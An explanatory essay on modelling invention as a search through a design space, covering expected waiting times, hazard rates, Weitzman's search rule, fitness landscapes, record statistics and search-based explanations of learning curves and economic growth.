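# Invention as search through a design space: how many attempts a breakthrough takes, and what investment does to the wait

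## Invention as search: the basic model

Economists and students of technology often describe invention as a search through a set of possible designs for some purpose, most of them useless. Researchers build and test one design after another until one works. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) traces the idea in economics back to Usher in 1929 and Schumpeter in 1939. Economists now use it to model drug discovery, materials research and growth, and some forecasters use it to estimate when researchers might find a workable design for advanced AI. The model is attractive because it lets them calculate how long a breakthrough will take from how rare working designs are and how quickly researchers test candidates.

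### The design space and the attempt

The search for a cheaper catalyst illustrates the model. Equipment that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen needs a catalyst to speed the reaction, and the usual ones contain iridium or platinum, which are expensive. The *design space* is the set of all materials chemists could try. An *attempt* (or trial) is making and testing one of them. The *success density*, *p*, is the share of materials in the space that would work as a cheaper substitute, and the *search rate*, *r*, is the number of attempts per year.

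An attempt can be defined in more than one way. *An Introduction to Electrocatalyst Design using Machine Learning for Renewable Energy Storage* (Zitnick, Chanussot and colleagues, 2020) describes a search through millions of candidate catalysts. Choosing up to three metals from a list of forty gives more than 10,000 sets, and the metals in each set can combine in many ratios and arrangements. Evaluating one candidate by computer takes roughly 1,000 simulations of how different molecules settle on its surfaces, and each simulation takes hours or days of computation. The search therefore contains millions or billions of attempts, depending on whether an attempt means a candidate or a simulation.

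Laboratory work has the same ambiguity. Northwestern University's *Clean hydrogen's iridium problem solved in an afternoon* (2025) describes a chip with 156 million tiny particles, each a different mix of ruthenium, cobalt, manganese and chromium. A robotic scanner tested the most promising ones. Counting the particles made gives a far higher search rate than counting the tests, but either count works as long as *p* refers to the same unit. Smith, Kulaksizoglu and colleagues, in *Accelerating the pace of oxygen evolution reaction catalyst discovery*, describe exploring all 156 million, but particles with nearly the same composition tend to work or fail together, so they probably amount to fewer than 156 million independent attempts.

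### The expected wait

Suppose a space of a billion designs contains ten that work, and laboratories make 100,000 attempts a year. Then *p* is one in 100 million.

Suppose researchers pick designs at random and keep no records, so they may try the same one twice. Every attempt then has the same chance *p* of success. Let *E* be the expected number of attempts. The researchers make one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and they still need *E* more on average. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. At *r* attempts a year, the expected search time is 1/(*rp*) years. In the example, that means 100 million attempts over 1,000 years.

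Now suppose the researchers cross off each failure and test the remaining designs in random order. Let *N* be the number of designs and *K* the number that work. In the testing order, the *K* good designs divide the *N* − *K* bad ones into *K* + 1 stretches. Because the order is random, each stretch contains (*N* − *K*)/(*K* + 1) bad designs on average. The search ends at the first good design, just after the first stretch, so the expected number of attempts is (*N* − *K*)/(*K* + 1) + 1, or (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1). Ahlgren (2014), in *The Probability Distribution for Draws Until First Success Without Replacement*, proves the same formula algebraically. With a billion designs and ten good ones, it gives about 90.9 million attempts, or 909 years.

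Perfect records shorten the 1,000-year wait by only 91 years because, at these odds, researchers rarely try the same design twice before they succeed. The wait with repeats is very nearly (*K* + 1)/*K* times the wait without them, so records halve the wait if a single design works but hardly change it if a thousand do. Ahlgren also shows that the two waits converge as the space grows while the share of good designs stays fixed. For most purposes the simpler formula, 1/(*rp*), is good enough. Doubling *r* halves the wait in either case, to 500 years with repeats and 455 without.

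### The spread around the average, and the hazard rate

The wait in any one search can differ greatly from the average of 1,000 years. With repeats allowed, the chance that nobody has succeeded after *t* years is very close to e^(−*rpt*). This chance falls to one half when *rpt* reaches 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so the median wait is about 0.69 of the mean, or 693 years. The mean is higher because a minority of searches take much longer. About 37 per cent outlast 1,000 years and 5 per cent outlast 3,000, while another 5 per cent succeed within 51 years. Even a forecaster who knew *p* and *r* exactly would have to give a range of about 50 to 3,000 years to be right nine times in ten.

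The table gives mean and median waits for a billion designs at 100,000 attempts a year.

| Designs that work | Mean, repeats allowed | Mean, no repeats | Median, repeats allowed | Median, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 years | 5,000 years | 6,931 years | 5,000 years |
| 10 | 1,000 years | 909 years | 693 years | 670 years |
| 100 | 100 years | 99 years | 69 years | 69 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 10 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |

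Never retrying a failed design narrows the spread of waiting times a little. With ten good designs, Ahlgren's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 830 years, compared with 1,000 years if failed designs can be retried.

When *p* is constant, a long run of failures does not bring success nearer. After 500 years without success, researchers who keep no records still face an expected wait of 1,000 years. Those who cross off their failures have ruled out 50 million designs and have 950 million left, ten of them good, so their expected wait is now 864 years, 45 years less than when they started.

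The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the discovery comes now, given that it has not come yet. With repeats allowed, it is *rp*, here one in a thousand per year, throughout the search. When the hazard rate is constant, the expected wait is one divided by that rate. Many economic models of research take this form. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 1980 model by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in which research spending sets the hazard rate. In models of this kind, discovery is certain if the search goes on forever.

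The hazard need not be constant. If nobody repeats a design, the chance of success per attempt rises slowly from *K*/*N* to *K*/(*N* − *n*) after *n* failures. It doubles only after half the designs have been tried, and with ten good designs a search gets that far without a success about once in a thousand times. Agrawal and colleagues study a hazard that falls. Their researchers use clues to rank the designs by predicted chance of success and test the best ones early, so each failure leaves a poorer set of candidates. They stop when the expected gain from another test no longer covers its cost, so a search can end without a discovery. However the hazard changes, if it sums to *H* over the whole period, the chance of no discovery is approximately e^(−*H*), provided that the chance per attempt is small.

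In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether real attempts have a constant chance of success. They looked at runs of failures that ended in a success in three large data sets: 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the founders and staff of 58,111 start-ups, and 170,350 terrorist attacks. If every attempt had the same chance, the share of runs that reach a given length would shrink by a constant factor with each further failure. The data contained many more long runs than that, even though the last failure before a success was better on average than the first. Among start-ups, this improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance.

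The curve that Yin and colleagues fit to the lengths of these runs implies a hazard that falls as failures mount. Some of this decline could come from differences between applicants. Even if each applicant has a fixed chance of success, the stronger ones tend to succeed and drop out, leaving weaker ones to accumulate long runs. A grant application also isn't a random draw from a space of designs. Still, forecasters should have a reason for assuming a constant *p*.

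### Why the size of the space settles little

Each choice added to a design multiplies the number of possible designs. With 20 yes-or-no choices there are 2²⁰ designs, about a million, and with 40 there are about a trillion. At 100,000 attempts a year, researchers would need ten and a half years to try every design with 20 choices and 11 million years with 40.

But the wait for a success need not grow in the same proportion. If the 20 extra choices don't affect whether the design works, as with the colour of its casing, the numbers of working and failing designs both grow a millionfold, so *p* and the expected wait stay the same. If every extra choice has one right answer, each one halves *p*, and the expected wait grows a millionfold. Most real problems presumably lie somewhere between these cases, and we can't tell where from the number of designs.

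Large counts are nonetheless common in writing about invention. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, the economist Paul Romer calculates how many mixtures chemists could make from four elements. He multiplies about 94 million choices of elements by 3,500 sets of proportions to get some 330 billion recipes, which would take nearly a million years to test at a thousand a day. But he counts the elements in order, so each recipe appears 24 times. Without the duplicates, there are just under 14 billion recipes, and testing them all would take just under 40,000 years. The average wait for a first success is shorter than the time needed to test every recipe by a factor of about *K* + 1, so if 99 of the recipes were valuable, chemists drawing at random without repeats would find one in under 400 years on average. Romer wants to show how much remains to be discovered, which requires many valuable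 recipes, not just many recipes. His better evidence is an actual case in which chemists who mixed elements to see what came out had found hundreds of compounds, including one of copper, yttrium, barium and oxygen that proved to be a superconductor at temperatures far higher than anyone had thought possible.

Patents show the same gap between possible and actual designs. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) studied the codes that the US Patent Office uses to label the technologies in each invention. Of the patents from 1790 to 2010, 77 per cent carry two or more codes, and about 60 per cent of new patents bring together a set of codes that no earlier patent had combined. Yet inventors have used only a tiny part of what is possible, since the roughly 161,000 codes allow some 13 billion pairs, as well as larger sets. The explanations that Youn and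 colleagues suggest include professions and markets, which keep inventors on familiar paths, and the uselessness of many combinations, such as an espresso-making toothbrush. Of these, only uselessness affects *p*, because professions and markets influence which designs people try. We can't separate the two effects using patents, because inventors don't patent the designs they tried and dropped.

Biochemists have done better because they can draw enormous numbers of designs at random and test them all together. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made six trillion proteins, each a random chain of 80 amino acids, and selected those that bind to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. With 20 kinds of amino acid, there are about 10¹⁰⁴ such chains, so they sampled a tiny fraction of the space. They still found four new proteins that bind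 ATP, which would not have happened if only one particular chain worked. In ASBMB Today, a magazine for biochemists, Szostak puts the density of working proteins at about one in 10¹¹. Four in six trillion is some fifteen times rarer, but selection can lose working proteins, which makes the count too low.

*How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* explains why such searches succeed for ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. An RNA strand of length *L* has 4^*L* possible sequences, but only some positions have to be exactly right or match one another, and a great many sequences meet those conditions. About one in 10¹² or 10¹³ sequences is a working ribozyme, so a typical experiment, which starts with some 10¹⁵ random strands, should include between 100 and 1,000 that work. At 100,000 attempts a year, even the higher density for the ATP-binding proteins would mean an expected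 wait of a million years. A test tube makes that search practical by raising *r*.

### What a forecaster has to supply

A forecast on this model needs values for *p*, for *r*, and for the way *r* will change over time.

The search rate is the easiest to observe, once the forecaster has decided what counts as an attempt. MIT News' *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments* describes CRESt, a laboratory system in which machine-learning models propose recipes and robots make and test them. In three months, it tried more than 900 chemistries and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. That is about 3,600 chemistries, or 14,000 tests, a year.

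The success density, *p*, is much harder to estimate. CRESt's search produced an eight-element fuel-cell catalyst with 9.3 times the power density per dollar of pure palladium, but one such catalyst in 900 chemistries is not an estimate of *p*. The models chose which recipes to try, so the ratio reflects their guidance as well as the space, and it also depends on the standard of success. The protein experiment did measure a density, because the draws were random and the test was cheap. For something that nobody has yet made, the only data are failures. A million random failures make a density above about three in a million unlikely, but they are compatible with any lower density, including zero.

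Budgets, staff numbers and machine logs record how *r* has changed in the past. Its future depends on how much people decide to spend and how much cheaper each attempt becomes. This matters a great deal over a long search, because the expected wait of 1,000 years holds only if the laboratories keep making 100,000 attempts a year.

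## Theory: how clues and structure shorten a search

Chemists looking for a cheaper catalyst among a billion materials have some idea which ones are promising. They can sometimes improve one part of a design without touching the rest, and they can start from a catalyst that works badly and make it better. Any of these advantages can cut the expected wait from thousands of years, if they searched at random, to a few years or less. But each depends on the design space having a particular property, and researchers may not know whether it does.

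### Ranking the designs

In the earlier example, ten of a billion designs work, and at 100,000 attempts a year the expected wait is 1,000 years. If a predictive model picks out a shortlist of a million designs that includes five of the working ones, the success density rises from one in 100 million to one in 200,000, and the expected wait falls to two years. A model can therefore shorten the search 500-fold even when all but five of the million designs it picks fail.

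Agrawal and colleagues model a search in which every design has its own predicted chance of success. A design includes or leaves out each of *N* elements, such as the building blocks of a molecule, so there are 2^*N* possible designs. Researchers predict each design's chance *q* of working, using theory, intuition or a trained AI system. Any successful design is worth 1, and each test costs *c*.

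The researchers sort the designs from the highest *q* to the lowest and test down the list until one works or *q* falls below *c*. If the first two tests fail, the chance that the third succeeds is the third design's *q*. The sorted list is therefore a hazard function, with the hazard measured per test instead of per year.

The other results follow from this list. The chance that the first *z* tests all fail is S(*z*) = (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q_z*). If *m* is the last rank worth testing, the chance of a discovery is 1 − S(*m*). The researchers make each test only if all the earlier ones have failed, so the expected number of tests is S(0) + S(1) + … + S(*m* − 1), where S(0) is 1.

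The table shows an invented case with three elements, and so eight designs, in which a test costs 0.10.

| | No model | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* at rank 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Rank 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Rank 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Rank 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Rank 5 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Rank 6 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Rank 7 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rank 8 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
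| Designs worth testing | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Expected number of tests | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Chance of a discovery | 73% | 69% | 77% |
| Expected profit | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The chances in each column add up to 1.2, so the expected number of working designs is the same in all three cases. A better model only moves the chances towards the top of the list, but this cuts the expected number of tests by two thirds.

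The weak model makes a discovery slightly less likely, because the researchers now give up after five failures instead of eight. If they had gone on to test all eight designs, the chance would have risen to 74 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues find more generally that discoveries come sooner and more often if the better model raises the chance of having succeeded by each rank and the number of designs worth testing stays fixed. When researchers can choose a new stopping point, profit still rises, but the chance of a discovery may fall.

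Better prediction helps most where researchers have little other guidance. Agrawal and colleagues cite three conditions from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, for a scientific problem that suits AI: a space too large to search exhaustively, a clear objective, and enough data (or a way to simulate them). They add a fourth condition, that existing theory predicts poorly.

### Weitzman's rule

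The model of Agrawal and colleagues is a special case of a problem that Weitzman (1979) solved in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. A searcher, whom he calls Pandora, faces several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown prize, and opening it has a cost and may take time. She can stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she has found.

Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price*, the sure prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box with that prize to fall back on. His rule is to always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and to stop once the best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. A box's reservation price depends only on that box, so Pandora doesn't have to work through every possible order of opening.

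Suppose a box costs *c* to open and contains a prize *R* with chance *q* and otherwise nothing. Ignoring delay, opening it with a fallback of *z* is worth −*c* + *qR* + (1 − *q*)*z*. The box's price is the value of *z* that makes this equal to *z*, which is *R* − *c*/*q*. If all prizes are equal, the best order is therefore by chance of success per dollar, highest first. If all costs are equal too, the best order is by chance of success alone, as in the model of Agrawal and colleagues.

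This order maximises profit, but it may not find a working design in the fewest attempts. Suppose one design has a 50 per cent chance of working and costs 10 to test, while another has a 10 per cent chance and costs 1. The rule puts the cheaper design first, at an expected total cost of 10, compared with 10.5 for the opposite order. But the expected number of attempts is 1.9 instead of 1.5.

A large enough prize can also make an unlikely design the best one to try first. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two production processes but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one in five chance of saving 240; otherwise it saves nothing. With interest at 10 per cent per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the company should develop omega first, which gives an expected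 value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the company never needs to pay for alpha. If it began with alpha and saved only 55, it would go on to develop omega anyway.

A forecaster can't assume that firms try the likeliest designs first. Agrawal and colleagues note that when designs differ in their prizes and costs, the hazard (the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed) can rise as well as fall as a firm tries them in the best order.

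### Testing the parts separately

A ranking helps researchers choose among complete designs. They can save far more attempts if they can test the parts of a design one at a time.

A lock with 40 dials and ten digits on each has 10⁴⁰ settings. Someone who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, they can set the dials one at a time, in at most 40 × 10 = 400 trials. At 100,000 attempts a year, the search then takes at most a day and a half instead of up to 10³⁵ years.

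Frenken, Marengo and Valente (1999) state the general result in *Interdependencies, nearly-decomposability and adaptation*. A search over *N* components with *h* options each takes at most *h* × *N* steps if the components are independent, and up to *h*^*N* if the searcher has to vary them all together. Their paper builds on Herbert Simon's work on how people solve a hard problem by dividing it into smaller ones.

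Most designs lie between these extremes. Suppose the 40 components interact in eight groups of five, so nobody can tell whether one component is right without setting the other four in its group. Each group has 100,000 combinations, and all eight together need at most 800,000 tests, or eight years. If two of the groups merge into one group of ten, that group alone has ten billion combinations, and the search could take 100,000 years. The size of the largest interacting group therefore matters much more than the number of components, and Frenken and colleagues use that size to measure how complex a problem is.

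Independent parts shorten a search only if researchers can measure each part separately. If a lock's dials don't click, each dial still has its own correct digit, but the searcher again faces 10⁴⁰ possible settings.

People also divide problems that don't divide cleanly. Frenken and colleagues argue that they have to, because the undivided problem is too big for them. A team that treats interacting parts as separate can find a decent design quickly but miss the best one. This tradeoff is worthwhile unless only the best design meets the goal.

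### Partial credit and rugged landscapes

Researchers usually measure how well a design works, not just whether it works, which lets them keep small improvements and build on them. In automated program search, a computer similarly scores candidate programs and varies the best ones. Biologists picture this kind of search as a walk across a *fitness landscape*, where similar designs lie close together and higher ground represents better performance. A searcher who accepts only improvements walks uphill and stops at a *local peak*, a design that no single change can improve.

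The biologist Stuart Kauffman built a simple model of such landscapes, the *NK model*. A design has *N* components, and each component's contribution to performance depends on its own state and the states of *K* others. The modeller draws these contributions at random between 0 and 1, and the design's performance is their average. Frenken and colleagues work through two examples, each with three components whose states are either 0 or 1.

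| Design | Performance if components are independent (*K* = 0) | Performance if every component affects the others (*K* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 011 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

With independent components there is one peak, 110, and any series of single improvements leads to it. When the components interact, there are two peaks, 100 and the lower 010. A searcher who starts at 001 can only go to 011 and then to 010, and is stuck there. A searcher who starts from a random design and picks at random among the changes that improve it reaches the higher peak only 31 per cent of the time.

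The number of local peaks grows quickly with the number of components, *N*, when every component affects every other. Each design's performance is then unrelated to that of its *N* neighbours, so it has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of beating them all, and there are 2^*N*/(*N* + 1) peaks on average. That gives two peaks for three components, as in the example, and about 27 billion for 40, most of them mediocre. In Kauffman's simulations, when *K* is small but above zero, there are fewer peaks, they are higher on average and tend to lie near one another, and the highest can usually be reached from the most starting points.

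A searcher can escape a local peak by changing several components at once. In the example, changing the first two components together leads from 010 to 100. Frenken and colleagues conclude that ruggedness depends on the method of search as well as on the landscape. But the number of possible designs grows quickly with the number of components changed at once. A design with 40 components and ten options for each has 360 neighbours that differ in one component, 63,180 that differ in two and 7.2 million that differ in three.

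To study how far a firm should search from its current technology, Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (1998), in *Optimal Search on a Technology Landscape*, combine a landscape of this kind with Weitzman's approach and give each possible technology a reservation price. Lobo and Macready (1999), in *Landscapes*, find that a firm should search far away if its technology is poor or average, and close by if it has already made improvements.

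This makes sense because a long jump leads to a design that has little in common with the current one, so its chance of being better is roughly the share of all designs that are better. That chance is one in two from a median design, but less than one in a million from a design in the top millionth. A short step keeps most of what already works, so the result is usually about as good as before and has a fair chance of being slightly better. Early in a search, long jumps offer larger gains at good odds. Later, only short steps have reasonable odds, and the improvements they bring are small. Lobo and Macready derive diminishing returns to research from this, without assuming that every attempt is an independent draw from the same pool.

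### When the search time explodes

Partial credit doesn't guarantee a short search. Computer scientists distinguish between *polynomial* time, which grows as a fixed power of the size of a problem, and *exponential* time, which multiplies by a constant factor with each added unit of size. Doubling the size from 40 units to 80 makes a search four times as long if the time grows with the square of the size, but about a trillion times as long if the time doubles with each added unit.

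In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) applied this distinction to evolution. They asked how the time a population takes to find a genetic sequence with a new function depends on the sequence's length. On many fitness landscapes, the time grows exponentially with length, even if many sequences would work and each has a broad slope leading up to it.

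Even a slope that covers a huge number of sequences may not help, because it can still be a negligible share of the space. Genetic sequences are written in four letters, so a random sequence matches any given target at about a quarter of its positions. Suppose selection begins to favour sequences only once they match at half their positions. For sequences of 1,000 letters, the chance that a random one matches at least half is about one in 10⁶⁴. Outside the slope, selection does not guide the population towards the target, so it changes at random.

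Chatterjee and colleagues then looked for conditions that make the time polynomial, and found one that they call a regeneration process. Some mechanism, such as gene duplication, keeps producing fresh copies of a starting sequence that is only a few changes away from the target. Most copies drift off in useless directions, but new ones keep replacing them. About 4.5 million sequences differ from a given 1,000-letter sequence in exactly two positions. Doubling the length to 2,000 letters only quadruples the number of candidates, to about 18 million.

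The same reasoning applies to inventors who keep returning to a working device and trying small changes to it. They can search a vast space quickly if the design they want is a few changes away. If it is thirty changes away and nothing in between works better than what they have, the search again takes too long to be feasible. So a forecaster who expects a short search has to argue that existing designs are close to the goal, or that a path of improvements leads to it.

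### When the ranking is wrong

The ranking model takes its predictions as given, but a breakthrough may be the kind of design that a predictive model gets wrong. Researchers train such a model on designs they have already tested, and those provide little evidence about a design that is unlike all of them.

In the invented table, suppose only one design works and the strong model ranks it last, giving it a 0.01 chance. The researchers test three designs, stop, and never find it. Without a model, they would have been willing to test all eight and would have found it after 4.5 tests on average. Faster testing doesn't help, because they only reach the end of their shortlist sooner.

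How serious this is probably varies by field. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect different returns from AI tools in biology, where data are plentiful, and in physics, where there are few anomalies to learn from. The economist Joshua Gans models how researchers with AI choose between novel and reliable projects. Under some conditions, they advance in equal steps, with each discovery exactly at the edge of what the AI can handle. He concludes that AI doesn't uniformly raise or lower the ambition of research.

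Agrawal and colleagues address the problem by extending their 2023 model so that researchers also run tests to improve the predictions. Researchers might begin with pure exploration on a neighbouring problem, choosing designs whose predictions are most uncertain or that lie in parts of the space with little data. Or they might explore throughout the search, moving an unlikely design up the list because its result would be informative. Each exploration policy produces its own hazard function, and the researchers choose the policy with the highest expected profit.

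Agrawal and colleagues say that a best policy for choosing which designs to test exists in principle, but that researchers would have to rely on rules of thumb in practice. Exploration also corrects some errors better than others. Testing the designs with the most uncertain predictions doesn't help when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction. Testing in sparsely sampled regions works better because it doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty estimates, but in a very large space most regions will stay untested.

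Weitzman's 1979 proof requires the boxes to be independent, so that opening one reveals nothing about the others. He thought it plausible that a searcher should favour boxes whose contents are closely correlated with others, but doubted that this could be made into a simple rule. Later work has made some progress. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning processes. *Searching in the Dark* finds that searchers who learn as they go should begin broadly and then narrow down, a pattern that also appears in online shopping data.

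Individual firms may explore too little, even where exploration would benefit their field as a whole. An exploratory test mainly produces data, and Agrawal and colleagues favour public subsidies because rivals and researchers on other problems can use some of that data too. Failed tests are especially useful for training a predictive model, but journal editors prefer successes, and many failures are recorded only in laboratory notebooks.

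## Theory: searching for ever better designs

Many searches have no fixed end point. Chemists with a working catalyst keep looking for a better one, and an attempt counts as progress only if it beats the best design so far. Economists model such a search as a series of draws from a probability distribution of quality. The number of earlier attempts determines how likely the next one is to set a record. The size of the improvement depends on the distribution's upper *tail*, which describes how quickly designs become rarer as quality rises.

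### How often records fall

Suppose chemists have tested *n* random catalysts, no two equally good. If they test one more, each of the *n* + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the new one sets a record with probability 1/(*n* + 1). That is one in ten after nine tests and one in a thousand after 999. The result holds for any continuous distribution of quality, as long as each attempt is drawn independently from that same distribution.

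By the same reasoning, the best of 2*n* catalysts is equally likely to be in the first half or the second, so a laboratory that has tested *n* catalysts has an even chance of finding no new record in the next *n*. More generally, the probability of no record in the next *m* attempts is *n*/(*n* + *m*). A laboratory that has searched for ten years at a constant rate has an even chance of waiting at least another ten years for its next record, and a one in ten chance of waiting at least 90. The expected wait is infinite because the sum of *n*/(*n* + *m*) over all *m* is infinite.

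The hazard rate is constant in the basic model, but here it is inversely proportional to the number of attempts so far. Some forecasters assume the same pattern for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human.

The expected number of records in *n* attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. This comes to 7.5 for the first thousand attempts and 14.4 for the first million, so the last 999,000 attempts add only about seven records. For records to keep coming at a steady pace, the total number of attempts has to grow by a constant percentage each year.

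The chance of a breakthrough also depends on past luck. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) shows that after a large number of attempts, *n*, the chance that the next one beats the current best is 1/*n* times a random number that averages one. About one time in 20, that number is below 0.05. The current best is then unusually good for the number of attempts, and the chance that the next attempt beats it is less than a twentieth of 1/*n*.

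### What the tail does

The record result gives the expected number of records, but not how much better each one is. If quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the share of designs better than *x* is e^(−*x*). Each record then beats the previous one by 1 on average, however high the previous one was. The expected quality of the best design therefore equals the expected number of records, and it rises from 7.5 after a thousand attempts to 14.4 after a million.

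In a *Pareto* distribution, the share of designs better than *x* is *x*^(−*β*). If the exponent *β* is 2, designs twice as good are four times as rare. The best design found in *n* attempts improves in proportion to *n*^(1/*β*), so with the same exponent, a thousandfold increase in attempts makes it about 32 times better.

| Distribution of quality | Expected best of 1,000 | Of a million | Of a billion |
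|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | just under 1 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 56 | 1,772 | 56,050 |

The expected number of records is the same in every row. The tail depends on how we measure the quantity. For example, if a quantity has an exponential distribution, a fixed base raised to that quantity has a Pareto distribution. A claim about tails therefore applies to a particular measure, such as power per dollar.

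### Applied and basic research

Sugarcane breeders in Barbados found that a search runs into diminishing returns and that a new method can revive it. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, describe a breeding station that selected the best seedlings from random crossings. This programme released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929, the station also began to cross plants deliberately for particular traits, which produced 14 commercially important varieties in ten years. The first five took about 1,800 seedlings each and the next nine about 2,700 each, while the old programme now needed 13,000 per variety.

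These returns diminished more slowly than the record result predicts. The new programme had tested about 9,000 seedlings by its fifth variety and 33,300 by its fourteenth. An increase of that size should bring 1.3 new records on average, but the programme produced nine more varieties. However, a variety can be commercially important without beating every earlier one, so the counts don't test the 1/*n* rule directly.

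In the model of Evenson and Kislev, applied research samples from a distribution of possible crop yields, and basic research shifts that distribution. Scientists test a batch of varieties in each period and adopt the best one if it beats the current yield. Suppose possible yields follow an exponential distribution that starts at a floor and averages one unit above it. If the current yield is *x* units above the floor, one trial raises it by e^(−*x*) on average. At 5 per cent interest, a permanent gain is worth 20 times its annual value, so a trial that costs as much as a tenth of a unit of yield for one year stops being worthwhile when *x* reaches 5.3.

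Evenson and Kislev call such a technology exhausted, but they mean this in an economic sense. Better varieties still exist, and cheaper trials would restart the search. Halving the cost of a trial would raise the stopping point by 0.7 units.

Basic research can raise the floor of possible yields, widen their spread or open up a new distribution. The International Rice Research Institute widened the spread by collecting 15,000 varieties of rice for breeders. If basic research raises the floor by a constant amount each period, and applied research consists of a constant number of trials per period, yields eventually rise at the same rate as the floor. Adding more trials per period increases the lead over the floor once, but doesn't make yields grow faster afterwards. For example, if the floor rises by 0.1 units per period, yields stay about 2.3 units above it with one trial per period and about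 3.9 units above it with five.

### Why costs fall along a power law

Manufacturers often find that unit cost falls by a constant proportion, typically about 20 per cent, each time cumulative output doubles. This relationship is a *power law*. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explains it as the result of random search within a fixed population of possible techniques. His theory also fits the common observations that costs fall slowly at first, that improvements come irregularly, and that they eventually stop.

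*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) works through the simplest case, a product with one part whose possible costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the current cost is *c*, the next attempt has a probability *c* of beating it, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average. After *t* attempts the expected cost is 1/(1 + *t*), which is 1 per cent of the maximum after 99 attempts and 0.5 per cent after 199.

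If costs are uniformly distributed near zero, output per dollar, 1/*c*, has a Pareto tail with exponent 1. The power law therefore depends on costs being able to approach zero, and any minimum cost, such as the price of raw materials, would eventually end it.

Most products have many parts that interact. In the general model of McNerney and colleagues, an attempt gives new random costs to *d* parts at once, and the inventors keep the change only if the total cost of those parts falls. A large improvement requires all *d* new costs to be low. In the long run, cost is proportional to *t*^(−1/(*γd*)), where *γ* measures how rare cheap versions of a single part are and equals 1 if costs are drawn uniformly. If *γd* is 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. If *γd* is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by 21 per cent, close to the typical figure for manufacturers. The total number of parts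 does not affect the long-run rate.

When some parts of a design interact with more parts than others do, the slowest-improving parts come to make up most of the total cost. If only one part is that slow, the cost can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly. If several are equally slow, their improvements average out and progress looks steady. So two technologies that improve at the same average rate can differ greatly in how predictable they are.

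The match with the typical 20 per cent is weak evidence for the model, because *γ* is hard to measure and *γd* can take whatever value fits. Historical data also record output, not attempts. McNerney and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which *d* is worked out from engineers' diagrams of which parts affect which, to see whether technologies with a higher *d* improve more slowly. They acknowledge that the inventors in their model try changes at random and ignore what they know. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that models of this type leave out the exchange between science and technology, which shifts the distribution in Evenson and Kislev's model.

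### Steady growth from rising effort

Research employment in the United States rose about sixfold over four decades, while annual patent counts and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, explains this with a search model of the whole economy. In the model, each patent is a record, meaning a technique better than all earlier ones for making the same product. Records become harder to set as techniques improve, so a constant flow of patents needs ever more research effort. Economists have since measured this increase in individual industries.

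Constant productivity growth also requires each patent to bring the same percentage improvement on average. If the distribution is fixed, it must therefore have a Pareto tail. Productivity's growth rate is then the growth rate of the total number of attempts divided by *β*. If the total rises sixfold over 40 years, it grows by 4.5 per cent a year, and with a *β* of 3, productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year.

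Firms keep paying for harder searches because the economy is growing, so each improvement applies to more output and a patent is worth more. In Kortum's model, population growth ultimately drives the increase in research. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the total number of attempts would rise by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. With *β* at 3, productivity growth would be about 3.3 per cent a year after ten years of research at a constant level and 0.33 per cent after a hundred.

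This conclusion depends on the fixed distribution as well as on the Pareto tail. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on the model, assumes instead that researchers learn where to look, so the worst design they might draw improves in step with the best one in use. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth.

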